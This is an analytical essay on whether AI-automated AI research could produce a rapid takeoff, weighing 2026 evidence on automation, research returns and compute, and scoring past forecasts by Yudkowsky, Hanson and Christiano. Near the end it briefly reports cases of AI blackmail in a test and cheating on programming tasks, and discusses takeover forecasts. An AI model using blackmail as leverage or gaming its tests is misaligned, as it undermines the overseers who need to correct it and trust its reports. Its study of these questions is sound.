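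So the answer depends on whether small experiments are good enough, and the paper can't settle that. Its data are also weak, especially for the second estimate. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed. The first estimate isn't secure either. When they calculated the price of compute in a different way, the estimate fell to 0.89, below the threshold of 1 that separates substitutes from complements. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, which understates the difference, since the condition for an explosion changes completely at 1.

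Even if labour and compute are complements, AI research could speed up a great deal. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a case that corresponds to a σ of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress at most about thirty times as fast, so that a year's progress would take about twelve days. If labour and compute have equal weight, the same formula gives a maximum of twice the current pace when σ is 0.5, and no increase when it is 0. Critics who argue that compute is a bottleneck therefore need to show that σ is well below 1, and defenders who accept a limit need to show that the limit is high.

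### A checklist of five premises

Rapid takeoff also requires software improvements to make AI far more capable than people. Ord says the growth model describes a "labour explosion", because in it AI workers become more numerous and cheaper but not more intelligent. He regards the model as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But he also notes that much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, and that progress may stall where no such check exists.

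Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that AI software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before reaching its limits. At the recent rate of about tenfold a year, that equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress. These figures are inputs to the calculation, so they can't be evidence for its result. The width of the range also matters, because 6 years of progress might leave AI well short of what 16 years would achieve.

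The table lists the premises that a forecast of rapid takeoff through better software depends on, and findings that would count against each.

| Premise | What has to be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | AI can do nearly all of the work of AI research, including the steps that hold up the rest | Important steps still wait for people |
| Returns | Research labour grows faster than ideas get harder to find, or the initial jump in labour is very large | Progress slows even as the AI workforce grows |
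| Compute | Better thinking can replace many experiments, or the limit on the speed-up is high | Researchers must test most ideas at close to full scale |
| Duration | Each round is short enough, and the rounds continue for long enough, to reach far beyond human ability within a few years | Training and testing times stop falling, or gains run out early |
| Size | More efficient AI research leads to AI far more capable than people across most fields | The gains stay in fields where computers can check the answers |

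Multiplying the probabilities of the five premises gives the probability of the whole forecast only if the premises are independent, and they probably aren't. An AI that could do every part of AI research might also be unusually good at designing small experiments and shortening training runs. If the premises were independent, someone who gives each of them 80% should give about 33% to the whole forecast, and someone who gives each of them 40% should give it about 1%. But in the extreme case where all five are true together or false together, the person who said 40% should give the whole forecast 40%.

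Forecasters can avoid this mistake by estimating how likely each premise is if the ones before it are true, and giving their reasons. Critics can use the same list of premises. A critic who gives rapid takeoff a 1% chance has to say which premise is likely to fail even if the others hold, or explain why several moderate doubts are independent enough to multiply.

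## How much of that case has been made by December 2026?

Evidence on the five premises grew quickly but unevenly in 2026. AI companies and outside evaluators have published many measurements of how much AI research is now done by AI. There are only a few rough estimates of the returns to research effort, and hardly any data on how much limited computing power or long training runs would slow progress.

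### Automation

Chan and colleagues collect figures that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published about its own work. Between January 2025 and May 2026, the share of its approved code that AI wrote rose from a few percent to over 80%. Between March and August 2026, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%.

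The 26% is more informative, because writing code is only part of research, but two data points can't establish the shape of the trend. A straight line through them reaches 100% in November 2027. An S-shaped curve passes 90% in January 2027 and could then take years to cover the last few percent, which have a large effect on the speed of research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, compared with ten times as fast at 90%.

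Figures like these can easily exaggerate. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

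METR's time horizons are an outside check, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how they are measured. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs an AI on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

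In March 2025, METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) put the best model's time horizon at about 50 minutes, and found that the best horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By 2026 the best models were too capable for the test, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and harder tasks. On those with checkable answers, public models now reach up to 27 hours, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. If that rate continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to do half of such tasks that take a person six months (about 1,000 working hours).

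Errors in the human times would have a fairly small effect on this date. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version he tried. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 would shift the date by a little over four months. He couldn't rule out that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time.

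A bigger problem is what the tasks leave out. They are self-contained, a computer can score them, and the human times come from people who were new to the project, as a freelancer would be. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people grade the whole result instead of running an automatic test. Kinniment and colleagues therefore included tasks that need judgement. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on hard-to-score tasks, so AI seems to be catching up there, from a long way behind.

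Other tests support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (Hong, 2026) describes giving six models some of its own work. None of them, including the two that lead its general index of AI ability, met the standard it sets for employees. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found a substantial improvement on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

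The automation premise isn't true yet, though the trend strongly favours it. The forecaster still has to show that AI will soon do the steps that delay the rest, and Chan and colleagues say there is no empirical data on which steps those will be.

### Is AI research already going faster?

AI could do a large share of the work without speeding up progress much, for instance if it mostly did tasks that weren't holding anything up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates the overall effect. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen people at the company and studied its internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times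 as fast.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

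METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. A small experiment gives some idea of how quickly this help is improving. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and they spent eight hours using it to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. The experiment covered only one task, which had a clear score, and the participants didn't have to decide what was worth working on.

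The public can't check most of METR's case, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. That judgement is some evidence, since METR took no payment and could say when its conclusions depended on redacted material, but it is weaker than evidence that critics could examine themselves.

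Anthropic's public estimate of its progress was more modest than its private one, though someone who distrusts AI companies might suspect it of exaggerating, especially in the month when it first sold shares to the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible, but it gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to two.

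A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy applies when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has reached the factor of two.

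Chan and colleagues use a much more demanding threshold, which is whether AI could keep progress accelerating with no growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input. In September 2026 they wrote that productivity gains from automation had not yet reached that point, though newer systems were probably getting close. Cotra's finding is compatible with theirs, because a company can double its pace once and then stay at the new pace. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on the returns to research effort.

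### Returns to research effort

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), which covers three subfields of AI research. Ho and Whitfill compared how fast software had improved with how fast the research workforce had grown. They measured software by how efficiently it used computing power in training, and the workforce by the number of people who had published papers in the subfield. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, so progress would accelerate in all three subfields.

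The 90% credible intervals for r are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last is entirely above 1. Li and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to the first interval and got a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, their model reaches infinity in a median of about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years, because r might be barely above 1. They offer this calculation as an illustration, and it assumes that AI already does all of the research.

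Chan and colleagues average the three subfields to get the λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01 in their growth model, and infer that progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation. That time varies a lot within the range of the central estimates. With β still at 1.01, the tenfold speed-up takes about 31 months if r is 1.2 and under nine months if r is 1.9. If r is below 1, this mechanism never produces it.

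The estimates of r could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly during the years that Ho and Whitfill studied, and some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have depended on it. If so, r would be lower once the amount of compute stopped growing. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training or in the software tools around it, which could make them too low. Counting authors could bias the result in either direction, depending on which neighbouring fields one includes. Chan and colleagues list these problems but can't say which matters most.

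The model's starting pace of one doubling every 4.5 months comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), in which Ho and other colleagues estimated that software efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

A year later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders have typically overestimated such figures.

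Outsiders usually estimate how much of the progress came from more compute and attribute the rest to software. If they overestimated the compute, they underestimated the software progress, and r may be higher than they thought. Kaplan's account also makes it less likely that new algorithms help only in ever larger training runs. But it covers only the size of the runs that produced the models, and the experiments behind them may have used far more compute every year. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and critics who expect a bottleneck would agree.

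Full automation would also suddenly increase the supply of labour, which could matter even if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a full day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten. The leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's AI, and that the company would use all of this capacity for research.

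### Compute, data and training time

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. Whitfill and Wu reached two conflicting estimates, depending on whether they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at full scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small systems, and more research might produce better methods.

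Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, uses METR's assessment to argue that Anthropic's labour growth has accelerated while its compute growth has not. If compute were a strict bottleneck, the extra labour would have made little difference, yet the pace of progress roughly doubled. Davidson concludes that this rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck view but does not rule out a later bottleneck, which he always considered more plausible.

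The formula from his earlier article shows why the doubling doesn't establish more. If labour and compute are weighted equally and σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.5, research labour would have to grow ninefold to make progress 1.8 times as fast. If σ is 0.83, it would have to grow only 3.5-fold. METR's findings are compatible with both values unless someone knows how much Anthropic's effective labour has grown. METR reported that it saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this.

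Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Developers have partly avoided this limit in mathematics and programming, where a model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that work. AI research suits this method fairly well, since an AI can change some code, run it and see whether training goes faster. In biology, an AI would often have to wait for laboratory experiments.

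Chan and colleagues say that direct evidence on training time is lacking. The largest runs can take three months or more. Companies can keep improving a model after its main training, and more efficient training shortens the runs, but nobody knows how far either can go. Li and colleagues calculate the effect of a fixed three-month delay when r is 1.39. With the delay, software quality no longer reaches infinity, but in the long run its logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. A system at 100 times the original quality would reach 10,000 times after about six months and 100 million times after about a year. Solving their equation gives roughly two to three years for the first thousandfold improvement, compared with about a year and a half without the delay. This delay would therefore rule out a literal singularity but still allow a rapid takeoff.

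### The wave of solved mathematical problems

Mathematics in 2026 may be the best recent example of a jump, as opposed to the smooth progress that the growth model describes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in early December by the LessWrong user djbinder, ranks open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. It counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most resolved in a single year was four.

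AI Impacts' method gives a rough size for this jump. Mathematicians resolved fewer than 32 of these problems in the earlier 34 years, or less than one a year. At that rate, the last six months' progress would have taken at least 34 years, so the discontinuity is more than 33 years. It would pass AI Impacts' hundred-year threshold for a "large" discontinuity only if mathematicians had resolved ten or fewer of the problems in those 34 years. Even so, it is much bigger than the jumps AI Impacts looked for, and didn't find, in chess and image recognition.

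The number of solved problems can jump even if ability rises steadily. The best mathematicians have tried and failed to solve the famous open problems, so nearly all of them lie just beyond human ability or further. An AI that improves steadily will solve almost none of them until it passes that level, and may then solve dozens within months. The hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year had the same effect on observers. METR's time horizons, which are based on tasks of every length, kept growing exponentially through the same period. Gradualists who cite that curve and believers in jumps who cite the list of solved problems would both be right about the measure they chose.

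This should worry gradualists more than it may seem to, because they expect a slightly weaker AI to give warning. If the outcomes people care about all lie just above human level, a smooth rise in ability can still surprise people. A later slowdown would be poor evidence that AI had stopped improving, because at most 68 of the 100 problems are left and they are probably the harder ones.

Djbinder found no evidence that AI had merely produced a lot of counterexamples by brute force. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results from the past decade.

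Mathematical results are nevertheless unusually easy to check. Proof-checking software can verify a formal proof exactly, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of attempts and keep only those that pass. Li and colleagues describe a collection of 722 AI-written manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, many with computer-checked proofs. The next day OpenAI withdrew three after somebody found a sign error. In a field without proofs, a comparable mistake might go unnoticed for years.

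Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI ability and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up similarly on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. The mathematical results are weak evidence on whether skill at proofs carries over to judging a research plan, because they would be about equally likely either way. Tests of judgement, such as METR's request for new evaluations, are more informative, and so far AI has done poorly on them.

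Some fields also need slow physical tests, which better reasoning can't entirely replace. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulates agents that look for useful discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. A more intelligent agent chooses better hypotheses but needs just as long to test each one. When tests took 100 times as long, an agent that chose perfectly needed 902 units of time to finish instead of 9.4. The simulation assumes that intelligence can't make tests shorter or combine several into one, which an optimist about AI would dispute. But it shows why superhuman mathematics could arrive years before superhuman medicine, even if the same AI works on both.

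### How early could anyone tell?

If takeoff had begun, people might hope to notice it in time. Li and colleagues work out the least evidence an observer would need to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. In their model, progress consists of separate improvements, or "ideas". Under steady growth, ideas of equal size arrive at a constant average rate, while under acceleration each idea slightly shortens the average wait for the next. Because the waits are random, a few quick discoveries in a row might just be luck.

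In the easiest case for detecting acceleration, the observer sees every idea as it arrives, knows the original rate, and knows how strong the acceleration would be if it were happening. To keep the chance of error at 5% in either direction, the observer needs about 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3) ideas, where ℓ is how much each idea increases the logarithm of the rate at which ideas arrive. The table applies this formula with λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and a starting pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. The formula is least accurate for very large ideas.

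| Each idea improves software by | Ideas needed | Expected time left before the model reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 130 | About 10 of 17 months |
| 5% | About 45 | About 7 of 17 months |
| 100% (a doubling) | 8 or 9 | About 2 of 19 months |

If progress comes in many small steps, a perfectly informed observer could recognise an explosion with more than half the time left, but if it comes in a few big steps, the observer would know only near the end, because so few steps happen before the explosion is over.

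Actual observers have a harder job. Someone who didn't know the original rate would probably need about 1.6 times as many ideas, though Li and colleagues haven't proved this. Someone who didn't know the strength of the acceleration couldn't be sure of detecting it after any fixed number of ideas, because a weak enough acceleration looks just like steady growth. People outside the companies see benchmark scores and product releases instead of individual ideas. Evaluators with access to a company may do better in one respect, because they can ask what caused a change as well as measure its speed.

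METR's estimate of 1.9 compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate after it. This is decent evidence that the pace rose at Anthropic, but a single increase could be the beginning of an explosion or a one-off gain from better coding tools. To tell which, METR would have to find out whether the pace kept rising. Even the size of the first increase is open to doubt, because the figure for all developers is 1.4. The absence of a clear explosion so far gives sceptics little support either, because the early months of one would look much like this.

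Waiting for certainty could also use up the time needed to respond. In Li and colleagues' model with doubling-sized ideas, a government that needs twelve months to prepare, and wants a 95% chance of being ready, has to start while software still takes at least 5.6 months to double. The current estimate is 4.5 months. The calculation applies only once AI does all of the research, and only if r is about 1.39, so this doesn't mean it's too late. But on those assumptions, preparation would have to begin before full automation and before anybody could be sure that progress was accelerating.

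| Premise | Best evidence by December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | AI did 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision in August, and time horizons double about every 3.6 months (Kinniment and colleagues) | Signs that AI can choose research directions and do other work that needs judgement, and data on which steps would hold up the rest |
| Returns | Central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 (Ho and Whitfill), and Kaplan's account of algorithmic progress | Estimates that separate the effect of researchers from that of growing compute, with data from inside the companies |
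| Compute | Progress at Anthropic about twice as fast, without a matching acceleration in compute (METR, Davidson) | Experiments on whether small tests predict large-scale results, and the redacted analysis of bottlenecks |
| Duration | Efficiency doubles about every 4.5 months, and models improve after their main training | Direct evidence on how short training runs can get, and on how long the gains would last |
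| Size | 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics resolved in six months (djbinder) | Similar results in fields where nobody can quickly check the answer |

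## Have past predictions favoured either side?

Nobody can test a rapid takeoff before it happens, but people on both sides have made smaller predictions about AI for almost twenty years, and many of these have now come true or failed. An outcome favours whichever theory gave it the higher probability. If both gave it the same probability, it favours neither, even if both sides claim credit for predicting it.

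### Scoring the 2008 debate

In 2023 a LessWrong contributor reviewed roughly 700 pages of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate to see whose predictions had held up. Using a single document made it harder to cherry-pick good or bad predictions. The reviewer looked for claims on which strong evidence had since arrived, then asked who would have been more surprised by events, a reader who had believed Hanson or one who had believed Yudkowsky. The answer seemed fairly clear for five claims.

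| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, AI or human brains copied into computers? | Copied brains, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky, though both were very unsure |
| Will AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes, as their designs become more alike | No | Hanson |
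| Will an improvement to one AI help the others? | Yes | Hardly at all | Hanson |
| What matters most for progress? | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Better algorithms | Hanson |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done a little better, but thought that different weights could produce anything from a tie to a big win for Hanson.

Yudkowsky's worst miss was on computing power. He guessed that a mind about as smart as a person's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996. But the modern AI boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition system whose makers used graphics chips so they could make it much bigger. From then until 2020, the computing power used in training doubled about every six months. Yudkowsky later attributed this growth to the researchers' limited ability. He may be right, but that explanation would fit any amount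 of computing power, so the prediction still counts as a miss.

More recent evidence supports Yudkowsky better. Kaplan says better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in models' abilities, which is close to what Yudkowsky expected. But a good 2008 desktop would need about three million years to do a training run of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the ceiling Kaplan gave for most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

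Readers disputed several of the scores. One thought the question about sharing should have gone to Yudkowsky, because developers mostly train each new system from scratch. Another replied that hobbyists were already passing GPT-4's abilities on to smaller models by training them on its answers. A third thought Hanson's score was too generous, since he had expected different skills to need a lot of separate engineering, and one general method has turned out to work for most of them.

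The reviewer left two other disputes open because the debaters hadn't been clear enough. One was whether AI could do without accumulated human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in 2017 without seeing any human games, which favours Yudkowsky, but language models learn from a large share of everything people have written, which favours Hanson. The other was whether a few insights would be enough. Yudkowsky has since recalled telling Hanson that humans have no "Car Design Cortex", and has said that general systems such as GPT-3 proved him right. The reviewer searched the debate for "car" and "cortex" and couldn't find the remark. One commenter concluded that if people still argue about how a prediction turned out after its date has passed, the prediction may have been no better than astrology.

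These scores are also weak evidence about the speed of takeoff. The two questions about sharing concern whether one project will pull far ahead, and Hanson himself expected an economy that doubles every week to month. Someone could give him every point in the table and still expect a rapid takeoff. Only the question about computing power bears directly on speed, because a shortage of computing power could slow takeoff.

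### From the village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that on a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, the village idiot and Einstein would be almost side by side, although people tend to picture them at opposite ends. If so, an AI that improved steadily would spend a long time below the village idiot's level and pass Einstein soon after reaching it.

Chess computers took thirty years to go from first beating an amateur in a tournament, in 1967, to beating the world champion. Progress in mathematics was much faster. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition in 2024. They won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2025, and in autumn 2026 one solved a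 Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. His timeline slightly understates what AI could do in 2024, because a Google system built for mathematics reached the IMO's silver-medal standard that July.

Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky can point out that AI crossed nearly the whole human range in about three years, and that human engineers still did most of the work. If AI does that work, the next comparable advance should be quicker. A gradualist can answer that three years is much longer than the "weeks or hours" Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008, and that anyone could watch each stage arrive.

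Both of them treat ability as a single scale, which is the part of the original picture that has held up worst. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. It passed Einstein at one task while still below an ordinary employee at another, so AI didn't enter or leave the human range at any single moment. Yudkowsky was roughly right about how quickly AI could cross that range on a well-defined skill, but nobody can yet judge his prediction for intelligence in general.

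### Looking for something to bet on

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky spent several hours in an online chat trying to find out where their expectations differed. They agreed that it would be best to make testable predictions about the next five years and see whose were better. According to Astral Codex Ten, this proved difficult because Christiano expected steady growth and Yudkowsky expected steady growth until everyone suddenly dies, and "these worlds look the same until you are dead".

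Yudkowsky had a similar complaint about gradualism, that it was hard to pin down. In his exchange with Christiano, he guaranteed that after any fast takeoff, somebody could look back and find earlier systems that seemed to lead up to it. For example, an hour before Fermi's pile sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost could. Christiano replied that he was happy to make gradualist predictions about jobs, revenue or any benchmark in use, and that Yudkowsky should name anything else he cared about.

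Christiano's offer makes gradualism testable, but he keeps some leeway because he expects smooth progress in crowded fields and allows for jumps in neglected ones. When Yudkowsky brought up AlphaGo, which overtook the best human Go players in 2016, Christiano answered that there hadn't been enough interest in AI at the time for progress to be gradual. A reader objected that whether a field counts as crowded depends on how one defines it. In the Wright brothers' time, flight was fairly crowded if one counts balloons and airships, but hardly anyone was working on aeroplanes. Christiano's explanation for AlphaGo is less convincing for the wave of solved mathematical problems in 2026, since the leading AI companies were by then competing over mathematics.

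Yudkowsky suggested some events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own:

- companies pay $10 million a year to good but not exceptional programmers;
- somebody spends $10 trillion on training a single AI;
- the world economy doubles within four years before the world ends.

Christiano didn't expect the first, and thought the second would come only after people had faced the danger from AI. He was willing to bet on the third, but admitted it would be unsatisfying if Yudkowsky could collect only right before the end.

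Unfortunately, this bet is very hard to settle, though it would be far more informative than anything else they discussed. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, meaning one without that earlier doubling, at about one in three. Yudkowsky thought it "massively overdetermined" that there would be no such doubling. If he would have put the chance at 98%, a fast takeoff would favour him by about three to one, while a slow one would favour Christiano by more than thirty to one. Yudkowsky took the bigger risk and deserves some credit for it, but only once the result is known.

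### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found that they disagreed about how well AI would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Christiano set out the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold, under contest conditions, at any of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of them, but Yudkowsky gave no number for that. They bet what Christiano called "1 bit of epistemic credit" rather than money.

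The bet's terms were less precise than they appear. Yudkowsky and Christiano based it on a public challenge that required developers to release the AI openly before the contest, but Yudkowsky said he would stand by his estimate only for the ability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano later wrote on the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had meant an AI built before the contest, and hoped that both the bet and the market would be settled that way.

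In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced a gold-medal score. The programmer Simon Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025) reports that OpenAI's experimental model worked under the same rules as the human contestants, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet. His post *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025) reports that Google's system got the same score, 35 out of 42. Both solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, which was the hardest by Christiano's definition. The market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed it. Yudkowsky therefore won on the gold medal, but Christiano's more confident forecast, about the hardest problem, was correct.

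If Yudkowsky gave an AI gold a probability of 16% and Christiano gave it 8%, the likelihood ratio is 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. A reader who had trusted the two equally should now be at 2:1, or about 67%, in favour of Yudkowsky. A reader who had favoured Christiano by 4:1 should still favour him by 2:1. Moving someone from even odds to more than 100:1 would take seven independent wins like this. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted towards Christiano by a smaller factor of 92/84, or about 1.1.

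Some readers thought that even 2:1 was too large an update. One suggested a factor of about 1.05, because neither man had spent much time on the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. Another reader, who offered no theory of takeoff, guessed 30% on the intuition that it would be easier than most people thought. By the same arithmetic, that reader beat Yudkowsky by nearly two to one and Christiano by almost four to one.

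Christiano had also written beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, but less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. Yet he said that the bet had little to do with whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. These statements are a little hard to reconcile, since going from 30% to 50% requires a likelihood ratio of 2.3, which is more credit than he was offering Yudkowsky.

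The result also surprised people much less in 2025 than it would have in 2021. Epoch AI argued after the contest that the result revealed little about the new models, because an earlier Google model had already solved a fairly hard problem from the US olympiad that May. Yudkowsky had been less wrong about how soon AI would win a gold medal, but the last step before it was ordinary, which is compatible with a gradualist view.

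### Can these forecasts fail?

Critics have often said that no outcome would count against forecasts like Yudkowsky's. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge in the most detail, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and were replying to people who say that their work will destroy the world. They criticise Yudkowsky and Soares's book, particularly its claim that AI trained by present methods will have alien preferences and will kill everyone once it is powerful enough.

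Barnett and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they want a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems. They think Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers parables instead, and that its main chapter on the subject contains almost no empirical research. When AI behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained it to seem friendly, so its friendliness is poor evidence about its motives. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. They say this is possible, but there is no reason to believe it without specific evidence.

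Yudkowsky and Soares do list cases they think their theory predicts, including a model that tried blackmail in a test, another that regularly cheated on programming tasks, and chatbots that drove users into delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is distinctly human behaviour, and so supports a theory of "human drives" instead. But it's hard to think of anything bad a chatbot could do with words that no person has ever done. If every kind of misbehaviour counts as human, the "human drives" theory is at least as hard to refute as the one Barnett and colleagues criticise.

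Two of the objections made by the book's critics also conflict. They call its theory untestable, but they also say that it would most naturally predict AI systems plotting against us, and that people rarely if ever catch them doing so. If the theory does predict this, it has been tested and has done badly. Their narrower complaint seems stronger, that Yudkowsky and Soares tend to explain new evidence after the fact and seldom commit to predictions beforehand. The search for a bet in 2021 supports this complaint to some extent, although Yudkowsky proposed most of the events and Christiano turned some of them down.

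Commenters on the essay answered that some arguments are about how a thing works, and that it is silly to reply to them with "there's no empirical evidence" when the thing doesn't exist yet. Some dangerous behaviour may indeed appear only in very capable systems, but an argument about a mechanism usually has parts that people can test early. Fermi's team tested whether a chain reaction was possible before they achieved one. They measured how neutrons multiplied in smaller piles that couldn't sustain a reaction, and used the results to work out how big a working pile had to be.

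Rapid takeoff is easier to test than the claim about alien preferences, because researchers can start checking its five premises before any catastrophe happens. A forecaster who would explain away every contrary finding is still open to the charge of unfalsifiability, but one who says in advance which findings would change their mind has answered it.

### Changing one's mind in 2026

Patel is a useful case because he published his opinions before and after they changed. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he called himself "moderately bearish in the short term". AI companies were training their models on tasks with checkable results, and he couldn't see why they would bother if they were close to an AI that learned as people do. Earlier in 2026, he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers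 within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

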